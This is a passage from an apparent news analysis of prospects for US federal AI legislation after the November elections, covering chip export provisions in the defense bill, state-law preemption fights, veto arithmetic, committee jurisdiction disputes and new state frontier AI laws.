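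The annual defense bill is the bill most likely to carry AI legislation before then, but the AI provisions gaining support concern chip exports to China. Lau and colleagues report that the leaders of both parties in the House support adding chip restrictions. A clause preempting state laws would be much harder to add, because Democrats can delay the defense bill in the Senate, and a party about to take over both chambers would lose leverage by accepting a broad ban on state laws in December.

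The November elections put Democrats in a stronger position to make demands, with at least 259 seats in the next House and 56 in the Senate. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centers strongly influenced their choice of candidates. A floor bill could pass the House without Republican votes, but it would need at least four Republicans to overcome a filibuster in the Senate. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take 11 Republican senators and as many as 31 Republican representatives, assuming every Democrat voted to override.

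A veto is a real possibility because the White House framework asked Congress to remove burdensome state laws and not to create a new AI rulemaker. Trahan's outline would preserve the stricter state laws and build on a bill that creates an Under Secretary with power to write rules. Companies that want one national standard have less reason to support a federal floor, because it would add federal duties without removing the most demanding state ones. CCIA, the trade group behind the $600 billion estimate, was not among the nine organizations that Trahan's office quoted praising the July version.

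Democrats must also settle who will write the bill. Hakeem Jeffries, who is expected to become speaker, in October declined to rule out a special House panel on AI. Some incoming committee leaders have since lobbied against such a panel to protect their own authority. Senate Democrats reelected Chuck Schumer as their leader on December 1 over Chris Van Hollen, who had supported a joint committee on AI. Schumer has not taken a position on the idea.

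The law firm Crowell & Moring expects the new majorities to press for rules on frontier safety, but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain because government is divided. Both parties support requiring frontier developers to have a safety framework, so they disagree mostly about state law. They could conceivably make a narrow trade in which Republicans accept stricter state rules on some subjects and Democrats accept a single federal deadline for incident reports. Neither party has publicly offered this trade.

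States may act before Congress does. Democrats took full control of six more state governments in November and won attorney general offices from Republicans in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. Some of these states may copy the existing frontier laws, which would give the industry more reason to want preemption and Congress more laws to argue over. The duties in New York and Illinois begin on January 1, days before the new Congress meets.
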